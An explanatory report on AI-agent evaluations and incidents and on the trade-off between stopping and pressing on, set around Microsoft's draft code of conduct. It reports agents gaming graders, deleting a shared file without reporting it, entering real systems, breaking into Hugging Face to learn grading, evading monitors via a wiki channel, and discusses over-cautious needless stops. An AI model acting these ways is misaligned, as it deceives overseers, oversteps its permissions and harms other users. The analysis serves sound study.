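In December, Gray Swan published the results of tests measuring how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. An agent could cheat by tampering with the program that scored it, reaching the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossing a boundary. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

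In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a cache, a store of files that several teams of programmers shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A rule against touching other people's files would prevent this kind of action, but a more careful agent might have had to wait for the other team's answer while the cache stayed full.

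The UK's AI Security Institute also found that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In August, Stokel-Walker described a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

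In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reviewed four of its own incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. If they had stopped to ask, little would have been lost beyond an unfinished test.

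A restriction does not necessarily stop a large group either. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how an evaluation graded them. In other cases, OpenAI's agents communicated with each other through an old wiki website, although their restrictions did not allow it. The same ability to find another channel would help agents get out of a deadlock.

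This evidence shows that agents often press on, but not that they do so more often than they stop needlessly. Tests of cheating do not count needless stops, so an agent that halted in every scenario would have a cheating rate of zero. The tests also often give agents a tempting shortcut, so their rates do not apply to everyday work.

Reports from users have a similar bias. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents that misbehaved. Its classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and a report can have several labels. The published categories do not include excessive caution, and users are probably more likely to complain in public when an agent deletes a database than when it asks an unnecessary question.

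A fair comparison would use the same runs of each scenario to count how often an agent finished properly, how often it stopped although a permitted route existed, and how often it crossed a boundary. Testers could then strengthen one safeguard at a time and see which of these numbers changed.

### Microsoft's draft rule and the price of stopping

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. Its main objective is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI" (Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*). The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026).

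THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Woollacott (2026) explains in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train its models and planned to revise it toward the end of the year, after a public consultation. The revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. The code also refers to filters, monitoring and deployment controls as safeguards that operate alongside it.

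The rule accepts that some harmless tasks will fail, but these failures need not block other agents. If an agent ends its task, releases its locks and reports the reason, the others can use what it held and somebody can reassign the work. No circular wait can then persist around that agent. An agent is much more likely to hold up a group if it obeys the rule but keeps waiting for it to change instead of giving up.

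The benefit depends on how the surrounding software handles a failure. If it automatically restarts the task with the same rules, the agent will fail again, and the group may keep repeating this without progress. If it ignores the failure, other agents may wait for a result that will never come.

There are several reasons to accept some lost work. A person can usually restart a task that an agent abandoned, but may not be able to recover a deleted database or take back confidential data that has been shared. A rule also gives little protection if agents may break it when it seems to get in their way, because their judgement of the situation may be wrong, as in the incidents Anthropic reviewed. Small evasions may also lead to worse behaviour. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

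The strength of this case depends on what a stop costs. Suppose stopping a harmless action costs $C$, a harmful action costs $H$, and the agent thinks the action is harmful with probability $p$. Stopping has the lower expected cost if

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If an unnecessary stop wastes one hour of work and a harmful action destroys 999 hours of work, the agent should stop whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%. In a group, the same stop may hold up 19 other agents. If each loses an hour, $C$ is 20 and the threshold rises to about 2%. An agent that considers only its own lost hour will stop at risks between 0.1% and 2%, even though continuing would be better for the group.

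A designer could let agents in groups take more risk, or could lower $C$ instead. If the agent saves its work and releases shared files before it stops, most of the other 19 can continue, and the strict threshold becomes reasonable again. But some tasks have no safe place to stop. An agent halfway through a payroll run, with some employees paid and others not, is as badly placed to stop as a robotaxi in the fast lane, so its designer should arrange for the approval before the first payment.
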